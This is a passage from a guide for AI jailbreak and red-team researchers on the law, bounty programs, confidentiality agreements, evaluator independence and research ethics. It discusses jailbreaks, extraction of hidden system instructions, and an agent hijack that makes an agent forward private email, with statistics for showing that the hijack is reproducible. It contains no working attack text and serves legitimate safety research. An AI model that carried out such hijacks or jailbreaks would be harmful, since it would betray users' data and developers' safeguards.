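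Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that the policy has no effect on civil lawsuits under the CFAA. A researcher therefore still needs the developer's promise not to sue. The policy also does not bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer crime laws, and the Justice Department can replace it, as it did with its 2014 policy. It may not have changed much in practice, since Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* describes it as making a longstanding informal position official.

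### The attempt to win a copyright exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. Some of the software behind an AI service is probably copyrighted, so researchers worried that its safeguards might count as such a measure. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. One existing exemption covers good-faith security research, but only on lawfully acquired devices or with the system owner's authorization. It is of little use to someone testing a model on the developer's servers without permission.

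The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) discusses an exemption that a petitioner named Weiss proposed for research into bias in generative AI models. Two supporters, HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group to which HackerOne belongs, wanted it to cover other harmful outputs as well.

HackerOne argued that the security exemption might not protect a researcher who exposed AI worsening racial discrimination in housing or lending, because bias is not obviously a security flaw. It also noted that the owner of an AI system might join a bounty program while another company running a copy of the system on its own platform did not.

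According to the Council, services obstructed research by requiring accounts whose terms prohibited bypassing safety mechanisms, limiting how many prompts a user could send, and using guardrails to block some prompts and answers. Researchers feared lawsuits as well as account suspensions they couldn't appeal. The Council argued that the research was fair use because it would copy little or none of the software and would not compete with it, and because correcting flaws could make the software more valuable. Klyman and other academics filed comments supporting the Council's proposal.

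An app industry association, the bodies that license DVD and Blu-ray encryption, and a coalition of copyright owners opposed the exemption. They said that it was broad enough to cover Blu-ray players with AI features, and that its supporters had not identified any access control that researchers needed to break. They also thought the technology was too new to make new law for it. Steven Englund, who represented the copyright owners at the hearing, said the Office "can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations and contract liability".

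In October 2024, the Register of Copyrights recommended denying the exemption from Section 1201, and the Librarian of Congress denied it. The Register accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright, but she did not think Section 1201 was the obstacle. A company that doesn't want outsiders to test its model can close their accounts even if copyright law allows the testing.

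She concluded that jailbreak prompts were unlikely to violate Section 1201, and her reasons are more useful to jailbreak researchers than an exemption might have been. She found that a service handles a jailbreak prompt like any other prompt, so the prompt may defeat the intent of a safeguard without bypassing or disabling it in the statute's sense. She also found that safeguards don't control access the way a password does, because an almost infinite variety of prompts will get through them.

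The Register reached the same conclusion about opening a new account after a ban. The researcher still logs in with valid credentials, and most district courts have held that this is not circumvention, even without authorization. She added that she was not endorsing the practice. It could still breach a contract or violate the CFAA, and breaking into the login system could also violate Section 1201. She thought spacing out automated prompts to stay within a rate limit was closer to following the developer's rules than to evading them.

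The Register also fairly criticized the supporters for offering little evidence that Section 1201 had deterred anyone. In one study they cited, researchers left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of their main experiment partly because repeated jailbreak attempts got accounts suspended. In another case, the image generator Midjourney banned a researcher, who opened two more accounts and finished his project. The Register accepted both as some evidence that account controls hinder research, but neither involved Section 1201. She also found no specific example of abandoned research in the safe harbor proposal by Longpre and colleagues.

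The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that the Office has to consult, supported the exemption. It agreed with the Register about accounts and rate limits but not about every jailbreak. NTIA argued that a prompt circumvents an access control if it extracts hidden instructions that a developer has trained the model not to reveal. The Register disagreed, but researchers should be more careful with hidden instructions than with other targets, because the argument under the CFAA is also stronger there.

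NTIA also asked the Register to interpret "security flaw or vulnerability" in the existing exemption to include at least some biased or infringing outputs. She declined, in part because nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption. The Justice Department's charging policy uses the same phrase, but because she declined, researchers can't cite the Copyright Office to support a broad reading of it.

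The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls the reasons for the denial "actually good news". The center hosts the Hacking Policy Council and so has an interest in presenting the outcome as a success, but the description seems right. An exemption could even have done harm by implying, as the Register noted it might, that research outside its terms was illegal. Still, a court could disagree with her. She considered only hosted services, on what she repeatedly called a thin record, and did not decide how the law applies to a model on the researcher's own computer.

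The Office opened its next round in June 2026. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports that petitions for new exemptions were due on August 24 and that the Office has grouped them into ten classes. The overview doesn't list the subjects of all ten, but researchers can check the notice of October 28, 2026 to see whether AI research is among them. Supporters' evidence is due on December 7, opponents' on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22. The Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for medical device repair, so the security research exemption should continue until October 2030.

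If one of the ten classes does concern AI research, its supporters will need examples of work that Section 1201 itself prevented. Even a successful petition would exempt only the act of circumvention, while other parts of Section 1201 restrict distributing tools for it (U.S. Copyright Office, 2021).

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, those with what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers can choose to follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show compliance. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers outside testing before and after a model's release.

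Developers that sign the Code must have qualified independent evaluators assess a model before release, in addition to evaluating it themselves. They can skip the independent evaluation if the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if they look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing, experience in model evaluation, and adequate information security. They must also agree to protect any commercial secrets they see.

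After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. This includes versions with the fewest safeguards, which help show how much of a model's safety depends on its safeguards. Signatories choose the evaluators but must publish their selection criteria.

The signatories also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for their tests or for publishing the results. This amounts to a legal and a technical safe harbor together, much as Longpre and colleagues had proposed in 2024. In return, evaluators must not:

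- deliberately disrupt the service, unless the developer has agreed to it
- deliberately access or use confidential user data unlawfully, and if they do come across such data they must collect no more than necessary and delete it as soon as the law allows
- deliberately use their access in ways that pose a significant risk to public safety
- use their findings to threaten anyone

Researchers also have to follow the developer's published disclosure procedure. That procedure may not delay publication for more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase a systemic risk. A developer would probably invoke this exception for a universal jailbreak that gets a model to give biological weapons instructions, and researchers and developers are most likely to disagree about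 timing in such a case.

The promise covers evaluators the developer gives access to under the Code. Someone who jailbreaks a model from a personal account without asking is in a much weaker position. The position of participants in a private bounty is less clear. Anthropic has signed the Code, but its jailbreak bounty has a non-disclosure agreement with no such time limit. A participant would need to ask whether Anthropic regards her as an evaluator under the Code.

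Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI also signed, according to the Commission's list as quoted by AI for Less Suffering. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign.

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. The Act also provides for fines. However, the Commission enforces the Act, not the Code, and developers may comply with the Act in other ways than by following the Code. If a signatory suspended an evaluator for publishing her findings, the Commission could consider this when judging whether the company was meeting its duties. The Code gives the evaluator no claim of her own, so she would depend on the Commission to act.

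National criminal law still applies within the EU. Portugal has one of the more explicit protections for good-faith security researchers. According to Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026), a 2025 law exempts them from punishment if they act only to find vulnerabilities, report them immediately and do no damage. Within ten days of the fix, they must also delete any data they obtained. Because that deadline runs from the fix, it suits conventional security flaws better than jailbreaks.

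### UK law and its delayed reform

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access to programs or data a crime and has no defence for good-faith research. Whether access is authorized depends on the consent of someone entitled to control access "of the kind in question". A person with an ordinary chatbot account has consent to use the chatbot. A developer could argue that this consent doesn't cover getting past the chatbot's safeguards, and it is uncertain whether a court would agree. Written permission to jailbreak the model would remove most of the doubt. It matters even more in Britain than in the United States, where *Van Buren* and the charging policy give researchers some protection without it.

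British governments have discussed reform for years. In December 2025, security minister Dan Jarvis said the government was looking at a statutory defence that would let researchers "spot and share vulnerabilities", as Computer Weekly reported. In February 2026, he told Parliament the review was still going on. That same month, the opposition tabled a clause that would have required ministers to review the need for a defence.

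The King's Speech on May 13, 2026, included reform of the Act in a planned National Security Bill, according to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*. The CyberUp Campaign, which represents supporters of reform in the security industry, called this "a genuine turning point". Others were disappointed once they saw the proposal. Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, told The Record later that month that it was "much narrower" than the legal safe harbor researchers had hoped for.

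A bill with a similar name reached Parliament on June 9, but Mondaq's *The National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026* (2026) describes it as a measure against organizations that work for foreign powers and mentions no change to the Computer Misuse Act. Researchers should not assume that the bill contains the promised defence, and should plan on the basis of the 1990 Act until a defence becomes law. If one does, they would still need to check whether "vulnerabilities" includes jailbreaks, because ministers have discussed the reform in terms of conventional cybersecurity.

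### Output that is illegal to create or keep

Most jailbreak research produces text that breaks the developer's rules but not the law. However, creating or possessing sexual images of children can itself be a serious crime. A researcher who tests whether an image model will produce them commits the offence if it does. Neither the developer's consent nor a plan to report the flaw is a defence.

The Hacking Policy Council gave "synthetic child abuse material" as an example of what its proposed copyright exemption would let researchers study. An exemption from Section 1201 would not have made that study lawful, because the laws against the images would still have applied.

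US federal law treats a computer-generated image as child pornography if it is indistinguishable from one of a real child in sexually explicit conduct, and a separate statute covers obscene drawings. The law on possession makes no exception for research. It has a narrow defence for someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement, without letting anyone else see them. That might protect a tester who came across one image unexpectedly, but not a team that ran hundreds of prompts to measure how often a jailbreak worked. Online services must also report apparent child abuse material to a national clearinghouse, so even a developer that welcomed the study might have to report the researcher.

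The law in England and Wales is at least as strict. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers "pseudo-photographs", which include realistic computer-generated images. Having a legitimate reason is a defence to possessing such an image but not to making one, and a person whose prompt generates the image has probably made it. In November 2025, the government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let it authorize AI developers and child protection organizations to test models for this material. The scheme would protect only the testers the government approves, and a university ethics committee or a developer could not extend that protection to anyone else.

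Independent researchers should never prompt a model for sexual images of children, even to confirm that it refuses. If a model produces one unexpectedly, the researcher should stop at once and get legal advice. She should not copy the image, send it to a colleague or attach it to a bug report, since each could be a further offence.

The law is less strict about research on other dangerous output. In Britain, for example, it is a crime to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist, which could include a model's instructions for making a bomb. But the statute recognizes academic research as a reasonable excuse. An academic who studies whether a model gives such instructions therefore has a possible defence if she can show that research was her purpose. Written approval for the study, dated before the first prompt, would be good evidence of that.

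## Joining a bounty or vetted access program

The easiest way for a researcher to get written permission to test a hosted model is through a program the developer already runs. The developer requires something in return, usually a promise of secrecy. She can also test from an ordinary account and stay free to publish, but she then risks breaching the developer's terms.

### What each route gives and costs

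A researcher with an ordinary account chooses her own questions and signs no non-disclosure agreement (NDA). She pays for her own prompts and can test only the version customers use, with every safeguard switched on. If the developer closes her account halfway through the study, she may have too little data to finish.

A bounty gives a researcher permission to run tests within its scope, and sometimes free access too. The scope can be narrower than it looks. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.5 biology bounty to the model in Codex Desktop, its coding application, so testing on the ChatGPT website fell outside the program. Anthropic does not say whether participants may also test from their ordinary accounts, so it would be safer to use only the free access it gives them.

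A program may also permit testing without promising not to sue. The May 2026 rules of Anthropic's public bounty for security flaws include a legal safe harbor. Anthropic says it will generally presume that researchers who follow those rules acted in good faith, but it keeps the final decision. The published terms of its jailbreak bounty have no such clause, so participants should check whether the NDA contains one and ask for it if not.

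Vetted access can give researchers much deeper access to the model. Established evaluation organizations sometimes test models before release or with the safety filters removed, which helps them work out whether an attack failed because a safeguard stopped it or because the model lacked the relevant knowledge. But the developer chooses who gets access and may want to review what they write.

Researchers can also enter contests run by other companies. Gray Swan, an AI security company, relaunched its red teaming contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Entrants should ask the organizer which developers have agreed to the testing, because the organizer can't waive a developer's terms on its own.

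The best route depends mostly on what the researcher wants from the work. A bounty suits a freelance red teamer who wants to be paid for a biology jailbreak. A doctoral student who needs to publish a measurement of how often jailbreaks succeed could lose a thesis chapter by signing the bounty's agreement. She would do better with an open-weight model, or with a written exception that lets her publish.

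### How the bounties compare

Of the programs below, only OpenAI's Bio Bounty Program, Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty and 0DIN pay for jailbreaks themselves. The others are useful mainly to people who find a different kind of flaw. Anthropic also takes reports of cyber jailbreaks through a program it opened after the Fable 5 suspension.

| Program and date of terms | Scope | Admission | Confidentiality | Top reward | Who judges |
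|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | AI abuse and safety risks, jailbreaks excluded | Public | No NDA announced | No amount announced | OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty Program, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks, biology | Application, rolling | NDA | $50,000 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Universal jailbreaks, biological threats | Application, rolling | NDA, including resolved jailbreaks | $35,000 | Anthropic, at its sole discretion |
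| Google, AI bounty, October 2025 | AI flaws with security or abuse impact, jailbreaks excluded | Public | Coordinated disclosure | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Google |
| Microsoft, Copilot bounty, 2025 | Security flaws in its Copilot assistants | Public | Coordinated disclosure | $30,000 | Microsoft |
| Meta, bug bounty, August 2026 | Conventional flaws, jailbreaks excluded | Public | Coordinated disclosure | None for jailbreaks | Meta |
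| 0DIN, October 2026 | Jailbreaks and some conventional flaws in many companies' models | Anyone who accepts its terms | Set by the agreement with Mozilla | $15,000 at its 2024 launch | Mozilla |

The Google and Microsoft terms and 0DIN's reward are at least a year old, so researchers should check the current pages before making plans. Microsoft's program excluded attacks that affect only the attacker, which includes most jailbreaks.

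Rewards for universal jailbreaks have risen. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 when it first invited researchers to test an unreleased safeguard, then up to $25,000 for a round on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025), and now pays up to $35,000. OpenAI's top reward stayed at $25,000 from its July 2025 round until July 2026, when the company doubled it (OpenAI, 2026). Rewards may have risen because companies value these findings more, or because jailbreaks have become harder to find.

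OpenAI also changed the task. In 2025, a winning prompt had to get answers to ten questions on biology and chemistry, and OpenAI offered a second prize of $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers using several prompts. The GPT-5.5 round had five questions, all on biosafety, and listed no fixed second prize. The shorter task could still be harder if the safeguards were better. Since July 27, 2026, new testing in the ongoing program has covered only GPT-5.6, so a jailbreak that works only on GPT-5.5 no longer qualifies.

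By comparison, OpenAI pays a base reward of up to $30,000 for a critical security flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Exceptional flaws can earn $100,000, or up to $172,000 with bonuses for good reports and past contributions. A universal biology jailbreak therefore earns a researcher more than most critical security flaws, but much less than the exceptional ones.

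Most participants shouldn't count on earning money from a bounty. MSPoweruser's *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore* quotes Anthropic as reporting that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to jailbreak a model in one of its bounties, for a reward of up to $15,000. A single full reward divided across those hours would be at most $5 an hour.

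The developer also decides whether a jailbreak deserves the reward. Anthropic uses an internal rubric to grade how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, and pays on a sliding scale. This is sensible because a jailbreak that produces vague or wrong biology is less dangerous than one that produces a working method. But Anthropic has a stake in the result, since a top payment is evidence that its safeguards failed. OpenAI's NDA for the GPT-5.5 round covers communications as well as findings, so a participant who thought OpenAI had wrongly refused a reward could not publish the correspondence to dispute the decision.

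### Showing that a hijack works half the time

Under OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, an agent hijack must be "reproducible at least 50% of the time". According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, the flaw must also be able to cause material harm and have a clear remedy, and researchers may target only test accounts they own.

Suppose a researcher finds text that makes an agent forward a private email, and the hijack works in 30 of 50 trials on her test accounts. Although her 60% success rate seems comfortably above the threshold, another 50 trials might give a different result because an agent can respond differently to the same text each time.

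A confidence interval shows how much uncertainty this leaves. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for success rates, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.6 and n = 50, the interval is centered on 59.3% and extends 13.1 percentage points either way, from about 46% to 72%. The hijack's true success rate could therefore be below 50%. For example, a hijack that really worked 48% of the time would succeed at least 30 times out of 50 in about 6% of such experiments.

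She would have needed 32 successes in 50 trials for the whole interval to lie above 50%. With 100 trials, 60 successes would be enough, giving an interval of about 50.2% to 69.1%. She should fix the number of trials in advance. If she keeps adding trials until the interval looks right, or runs several batches and reports only the best, the result will overstate how reliable the hijack is. Each trial should also start from a fresh session, so that one success doesn't make the next more likely.

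OpenAI doesn't specify a number of trials in its announcement, or whether the rule refers to the observed rate or the true one. On the simplest reading, 30 out of 50 would pass. The researcher still has reason to collect more data, because OpenAI may repeat the test. If it ran only ten trials, a hijack with a true success rate of 60% would have about a one-in-six chance of succeeding fewer than five times, and OpenAI might wrongly reject the report. A log of every trial, with dates and product versions, would help her contest the rejection.

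### The dispute over confidentiality

Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak bounty may disclose that the program exists and that they take part. Their NDA covers jailbreaks, fixed or not, as well as the test questions, details of the safeguards, information about the models, and the identities of other participants. OpenAI's NDA for the GPT-5.5 round covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Neither company's published terms include an end date for these duties.

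There is a good case for keeping some of this secret. Exploiting an ordinary software flaw usually takes skill, even after reading about it, but anyone can copy a jailbreak prompt. A universal jailbreak would also help with many dangerous questions. Even after a developer fixes one model, the same prompt or a small variation might work on another company's model or on an older model that someone can still run. The test questions are also sensitive because they show what specialists consider most useful to someone making a biological weapon. Publishing them would also make them useless as a test, because developers could train models to refuse those particular questions.

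These arguments apply to the prompts, the questions and the model's answers, but the agreements cover much more. A participant who spent 40 hours on a bounty and found nothing could say so without doing harm, and other scientists would learn something about how hard the safeguards were to beat. If another participant thought the questions were too easy, or that the rubric failed to count serious answers, readers of the company's results would want to know. Under an NDA that covers "findings", neither participant can safely publish this without permission.

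Anthropic may use, store, share and publish participants' data indefinitely for its safety research, model development and related purposes. This includes data submitted to its products in connection with the program, so it probably covers failed prompts as well as formal reports. Anthropic's published figures on the 183 participants show that a company can release useful statistics without releasing a jailbreak. But as long as only the company can release them, the public has to rely on it for information about tests of its own product.

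Anthropic is more permissive about conventional security flaws. Participants in its public security bounty may report similar vulnerabilities to other organizations, and Anthropic promises that it "will never attempt to restrict such disclosures". A jailbreak is, if anything, more likely than a server misconfiguration to affect a competitor's product, so there seems to be little reason for the jailbreak bounty to forbid even private warnings to other developers.

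Independent researchers have pressed for arrangements that would make such warnings routine. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) introduced a paper by 34 authors that called for researcher protections and shared infrastructure for reporting and coordination. Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, recommends in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators maximize transparency by default and let others replicate their work where feasible.

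On balance, developers are right to keep working biology jailbreaks secret, in some cases long after a fix, but the argument for keeping statistics and criticism secret is weak. Before signing, a researcher can ask the company to:

- let her publish aggregate results and general conclusions that contain no prompts or dangerous answers
- let her warn other affected developers in confidence
- exclude work she did before joining or does independently of the program
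- set a date for reviewing whether each restriction is still needed

She should also keep a dated record of what she knew before joining, in case she and the company later disagree about whether a method in her next paper came from the program. If the company refuses all four requests, she will at least know what she would give up by joining.

### Researcher access and trusted access for cybersecurity

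Developers also run access programs that don't pay for findings. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gives free API credits to people working on AI safety and alignment, and OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered credits worth up to $1,000. Credits can make a large study affordable, but they don't change the usage policy, so a researcher who receives them still needs written permission for jailbreaks.

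Trusted access programs for cybersecurity, such as Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, loosen some safeguards for vetted users who test other systems, but they don't authorize those users to jailbreak the model itself. OpenAI introduced its program, which relies on identity checks, in February 2026.

Trusted access can also confuse the results of a jailbreak study. If a verified user gets exploit code from a model, the safeguards may be working as the developer intended for that user. A study of how well the public is protected has to test the public version. A less restricted version is better for measuring what an attacker would gain by defeating the safeguards. A study that uses both versions should report their results separately.

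In all these programs, developers decide who gets and keeps access, and they sometimes withdraw it wrongly. The programs also tend to favor applicants with institutional affiliations and track records. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that evaluation is concentrated in well-resourced settings and that people from the Global South are consistently underrepresented. This matters particularly for jailbreak research because a team that speaks only English may miss weaknesses that appear in other languages.

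### What independent evaluators should insist on

Bounty hunters get paid only if they find something, so they are not independent evaluators in the usual sense. They have no financial reason to spend weeks confirming that a safeguard works, and some reason to exaggerate a partial success. An organization that assesses a model for the public has to be equally willing to report that a safeguard works or that it fails.

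The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organizations, wrote a standard called "AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations" (cited in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026). The first version dates from December 2025, and its lead author, Conrad Stosz, is a former acting director of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Transluce, the non-profit lab that hosted the launch, lists speakers from groups including RAND, METR and SecureBio in its announcement, *AI Evaluator Forum*.

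SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped to write the standard, groups its requirements under five headings and explains how it meets each one:

- Sufficient access and resources. SecureBio tests versions as close as possible to the one the public will get, and also requests versions without safety filters or safety training. If it thinks its access was inadequate, it reports this publicly.
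- Few conflicts of interest. It sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment, but it never accepts funding that depends on the results. It discloses its funding and other potential conflicts.
- Control over the analysis. It chooses the methods and writes its own conclusions. Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information for redaction.
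- Transparent methods and results. It publishes which tests it ran, with which tools and settings, on which version of the model, and when.
- Protection of sensitive information. It withholds dangerous details and protected intellectual property, and indicates whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions.

The details under each heading are SecureBio's own practices, so another organization could follow AEF-1 somewhat differently. SecureBio is also describing its own compliance. Still, its redaction rules offer a practical answer to the confidentiality dispute, because they let readers learn that a safeguard failed without learning how to defeat it. SecureBio decides what is too dangerous to publish by using an existing set of requests that models should refuse, consulting people in academia, civil society and government, or both. Developers cannot remove results just for being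 unfavorable.

The hard part is deciding what counts as confidential business information. A company could argue that a filter's weakness reveals how the filter works, while the evaluator sees the weakness as the main finding. The Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded an arrangement that let evaluators publish independently after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work. This preserves independence only if the contract limits the reasons for redacting. Before testing, an evaluator should settle those reasons, a deadline for the review, and who resolves disagreements.

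Evaluators also disagree about how much help they can accept from developers. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do and contributed to AEF-1, has not accepted funding from AI companies and does not take donations from employees of frontier developers, but it does use significant amounts of free model access from developers. Refusing money removes one source of pressure, but an organization that relies on free access could still lose it after publishing something a developer disliked.

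Independence also requires some privacy from the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people can't fully trust an evaluation if the evaluator lacks adequate privacy. A developer that sees the test questions could train its model to pass them without making it safer. SecureBio goes beyond AEF-1 by keeping some tasks entirely private and comparing the model's performance on those with its performance on the rest. It also forbids companies to train on any of its evaluations. In Anthropic's bounty, by contrast, Anthropic writes the questions and may use participants' data for model development. That is reasonable in a program meant to improve Anthropic's safeguards, but it makes the bounty a poor substitute for outside evaluation.

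In return, developers can reasonably expect evaluators to protect what they learn. METR (2026) restricts most of its services to preapproved devices, controls which test transcripts its researchers can open, and keeps a log of slips and near misses. An independent researcher working alone could adopt the log and some of the access controls, but would struggle to afford everything a company might demand. RUSI (2026), a British defense and security think tank, has proposed shared tiers of access with matching security controls, in a project that Google supported. Under such a system, someone who only sends prompts to a released model should need less security than someone handling its weights.

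AEF-1 does not bind developers, who can choose an evaluator that asks for less. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading AI developers, recognizes that outside assessments can add independence and expertise, including in tests of safeguards, but describes them as something to use "where appropriate". Developers usually decide when that is. Evaluators' main leverage is to refuse the work or publish the conditions they worked under. A small organization that needs the contract may find both difficult, which is a good reason for evaluators to agree on minimum conditions.

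## Planning the study and protecting the people involved

A developer's permission covers only what researchers may do to its model. Researchers have to plan separately for the people their study could harm, such as a student who spends a month grading violent answers or a stranger whose private messages end up in a test prompt. The principles for this planning come mostly from medicine.

### The four Menlo principles

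*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) sets out four principles for research on information and communication technology. Three come from the Belmont Report, a 1979 US guide for biomedical and behavioral research. The fourth, respect for law and public interest, was implicit in Belmont. According to *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025), the US Department of Homeland Security funded the Menlo Report but has since archived it without a replacement. USENIX, which runs one of the leading security conferences, still strongly encourages authors to read it. The report predates chatbots, so applying it to jailbreaks takes some interpretation.

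Respect for persons mainly means informed consent. People who take part in a study should know what it involves, agree freely, and be able to leave without penalty. In a jailbreak study, the people who write the prompts and grade the answers are the most likely to need this protection. A student who hears only that she will "evaluate chatbot responses" has not consented to reading descriptions of torture. Consent for one purpose also does not cover another, so a team that recruited volunteers to test a model's safeguards would have to ask again before using the transcripts to study the volunteers. Respect for persons also applies to people who are not subjects but whom the research affects, such as other customers of the service.

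Under the principle of beneficence, researchers should assess risks and benefits systematically and then reduce the risks. Only benefits to society can justify the risks, so a publication or a bounty payment doesn't count. In jailbreak research, the risk depends largely on how much dangerous material the team needs to produce. A team testing whether a model refuses may need only the first few lines of an answer, so it can cap the length of the output. Testing whether the answer would help someone make a weapon requires the full text and an expert to judge it, so the study needs a stronger justification. *The Menlo Report* expects researchers to prepare for the worst plausible outcome, for instance with a list of people to notify. It doesn't require them to eliminate all risk, warning that this would discourage useful work.

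Justice is about who bears the burdens of research and who benefits. Researchers should not choose people merely because they are convenient. A team studying racist abuse might want graders from the groups the abuse targets, because they would recognize allusions that others miss. This is a defensible reason because it relates to the research, but those graders would probably also bear more of the distress, so the team could offer them shorter sessions and better pay. It would be much harder to defend giving the worst material to low-paid contractors just because the senior researchers would rather not read it.

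Respect for law and public interest requires researchers to find out which laws and contracts (including a developer's terms of service) apply, be open about their methods, and answer for what they do. *The Menlo Report* recognizes that a law may conflict with the public interest, but researchers who break a law for that reason need an ethically defensible justification and must accept the consequences. A jailbreak study that breaches a developer's terms is therefore not automatically unethical, but the team would have to explain why it didn't ask for permission, or why it went ahead after the developer refused.

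### Why an ethics board may find no human subjects

University ethics boards, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the US, mainly review research on human subjects. Under the US definition quoted in *The Menlo Report*, a human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains either data through intervention or interaction with that person, or identifiable private information. Someone who sends 500 prompts to a chatbot and scores the answers is collecting data about the chatbot, so a board could correctly decide that the study has no human subjects, even if one answer is a workable recipe for a nerve agent.

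Small changes to the design can bring people back in. A study probably does have human subjects if the team:

- recruits people to attempt jailbreaks and measures how their experience affects their success
- uses real users' conversations as prompts and could identify the users
- gives volunteers jailbroken answers to see whether they perform a task better
- surveys its own testers about distress

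Graders are a borderline case. If the team wants only their verdicts on the model, the graders are closer to staff than to subjects. If the team also analyzes why they disagree, it is collecting data about them. A researcher who isn't sure should ask the board and describe the risks fully. One security researcher told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that he had seen authors give a board as little information as possible to get an easy approval.

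The "hypocrite commits" study is the best-known warning about relying on an ethics board's decision. Researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted flawed changes to the open-source operating system Linux to see whether its maintainers would notice. They didn't realize that they were experimenting on the maintainers, who had not consented, and they had not sought ethics approval. During peer review, they were advised to contact their board, which decided that the work was not human subjects research. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper, but the researchers withdrew it after the Linux community objected.

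*The Menlo Report* proposes asking whether research could harm people, including those who are not its subjects. This test suits jailbreak research better than asking only whether a study has human subjects, because most of the possible victims never have contact with the researcher. Ethics review boards may also lack the technical knowledge to recognize a risk. USENIX tells authors that a board's approval does not replace their own ethical analysis.

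Many independent researchers have no ethics board to consult. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024) suggests that these researchers work through the ethical questions systematically and invite someone outside the project to challenge them. For a jailbreak study, that person should ideally know something about the dangerous subject as well as about AI. A chemist, for example, might immediately spot the danger in a test question that the researchers thought was harmless.

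### The USENIX policy, step by step

The USENIX Security Symposium accepts papers on attacks, including jailbreaks. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) required every paper for the August 2026 conference to include an ethics appendix of up to one page. Authors had to analyze the consequences for everyone the research might affect, or justify another approach. They also had to attest that they believed the research and their planned next steps were ethical.

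Suppose a university team wants to measure how often a known jailbreak gets three hosted chat models to write threats against religious minorities and advice on poisoning someone. Its first step is to list the stakeholders. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) explains that researchers have to know who the stakeholders are before they can reason about the study's effects. USENIX expects authors to consider individuals, companies, society and the research team itself. *The Menlo Report* adds malicious actors, because published results might help them.

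The second step is to assess how the testing could harm each stakeholder, and then how publication could. USENIX distinguishes tangible harms, such as financial loss or exposure to disturbing content, from violations of rights. Reading strangers' private chats without permission violates their privacy even if nobody suffers any other loss. The team's analysis might look like this:

| Stakeholder | Possible harm during testing | Possible harm after publication | Mitigation |
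|---|---|---|---|
| Testers and graders | Distress, loss of their accounts | Harassment over the findings | Freedom to refuse topics, separate research accounts |
| Developers | Computing costs, staff time spent on false alarms | Copycat attacks, damage to reputation | Few prompts, notice before publication |
| Other users of the models | Slower service | Little direct harm | Requests spaced out over time |
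| Religious minorities | Threats that leak from storage | Threats that others write with the jailbreak | Restricted storage, no full examples in the paper |
| People someone might poison | Advice that leaks from storage | Advice that others obtain with the jailbreak | Short outputs, expert review before release |
| The university | A complaint from a developer | A legal claim | Written permission |

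The third step is to state the mitigations and the harms that remain despite them. For example, the team could withhold its prompts, but a skilled reader might still reconstruct the jailbreak from a general description of how it works. USENIX wants authors to report these remaining harms as well as the ones they have addressed.

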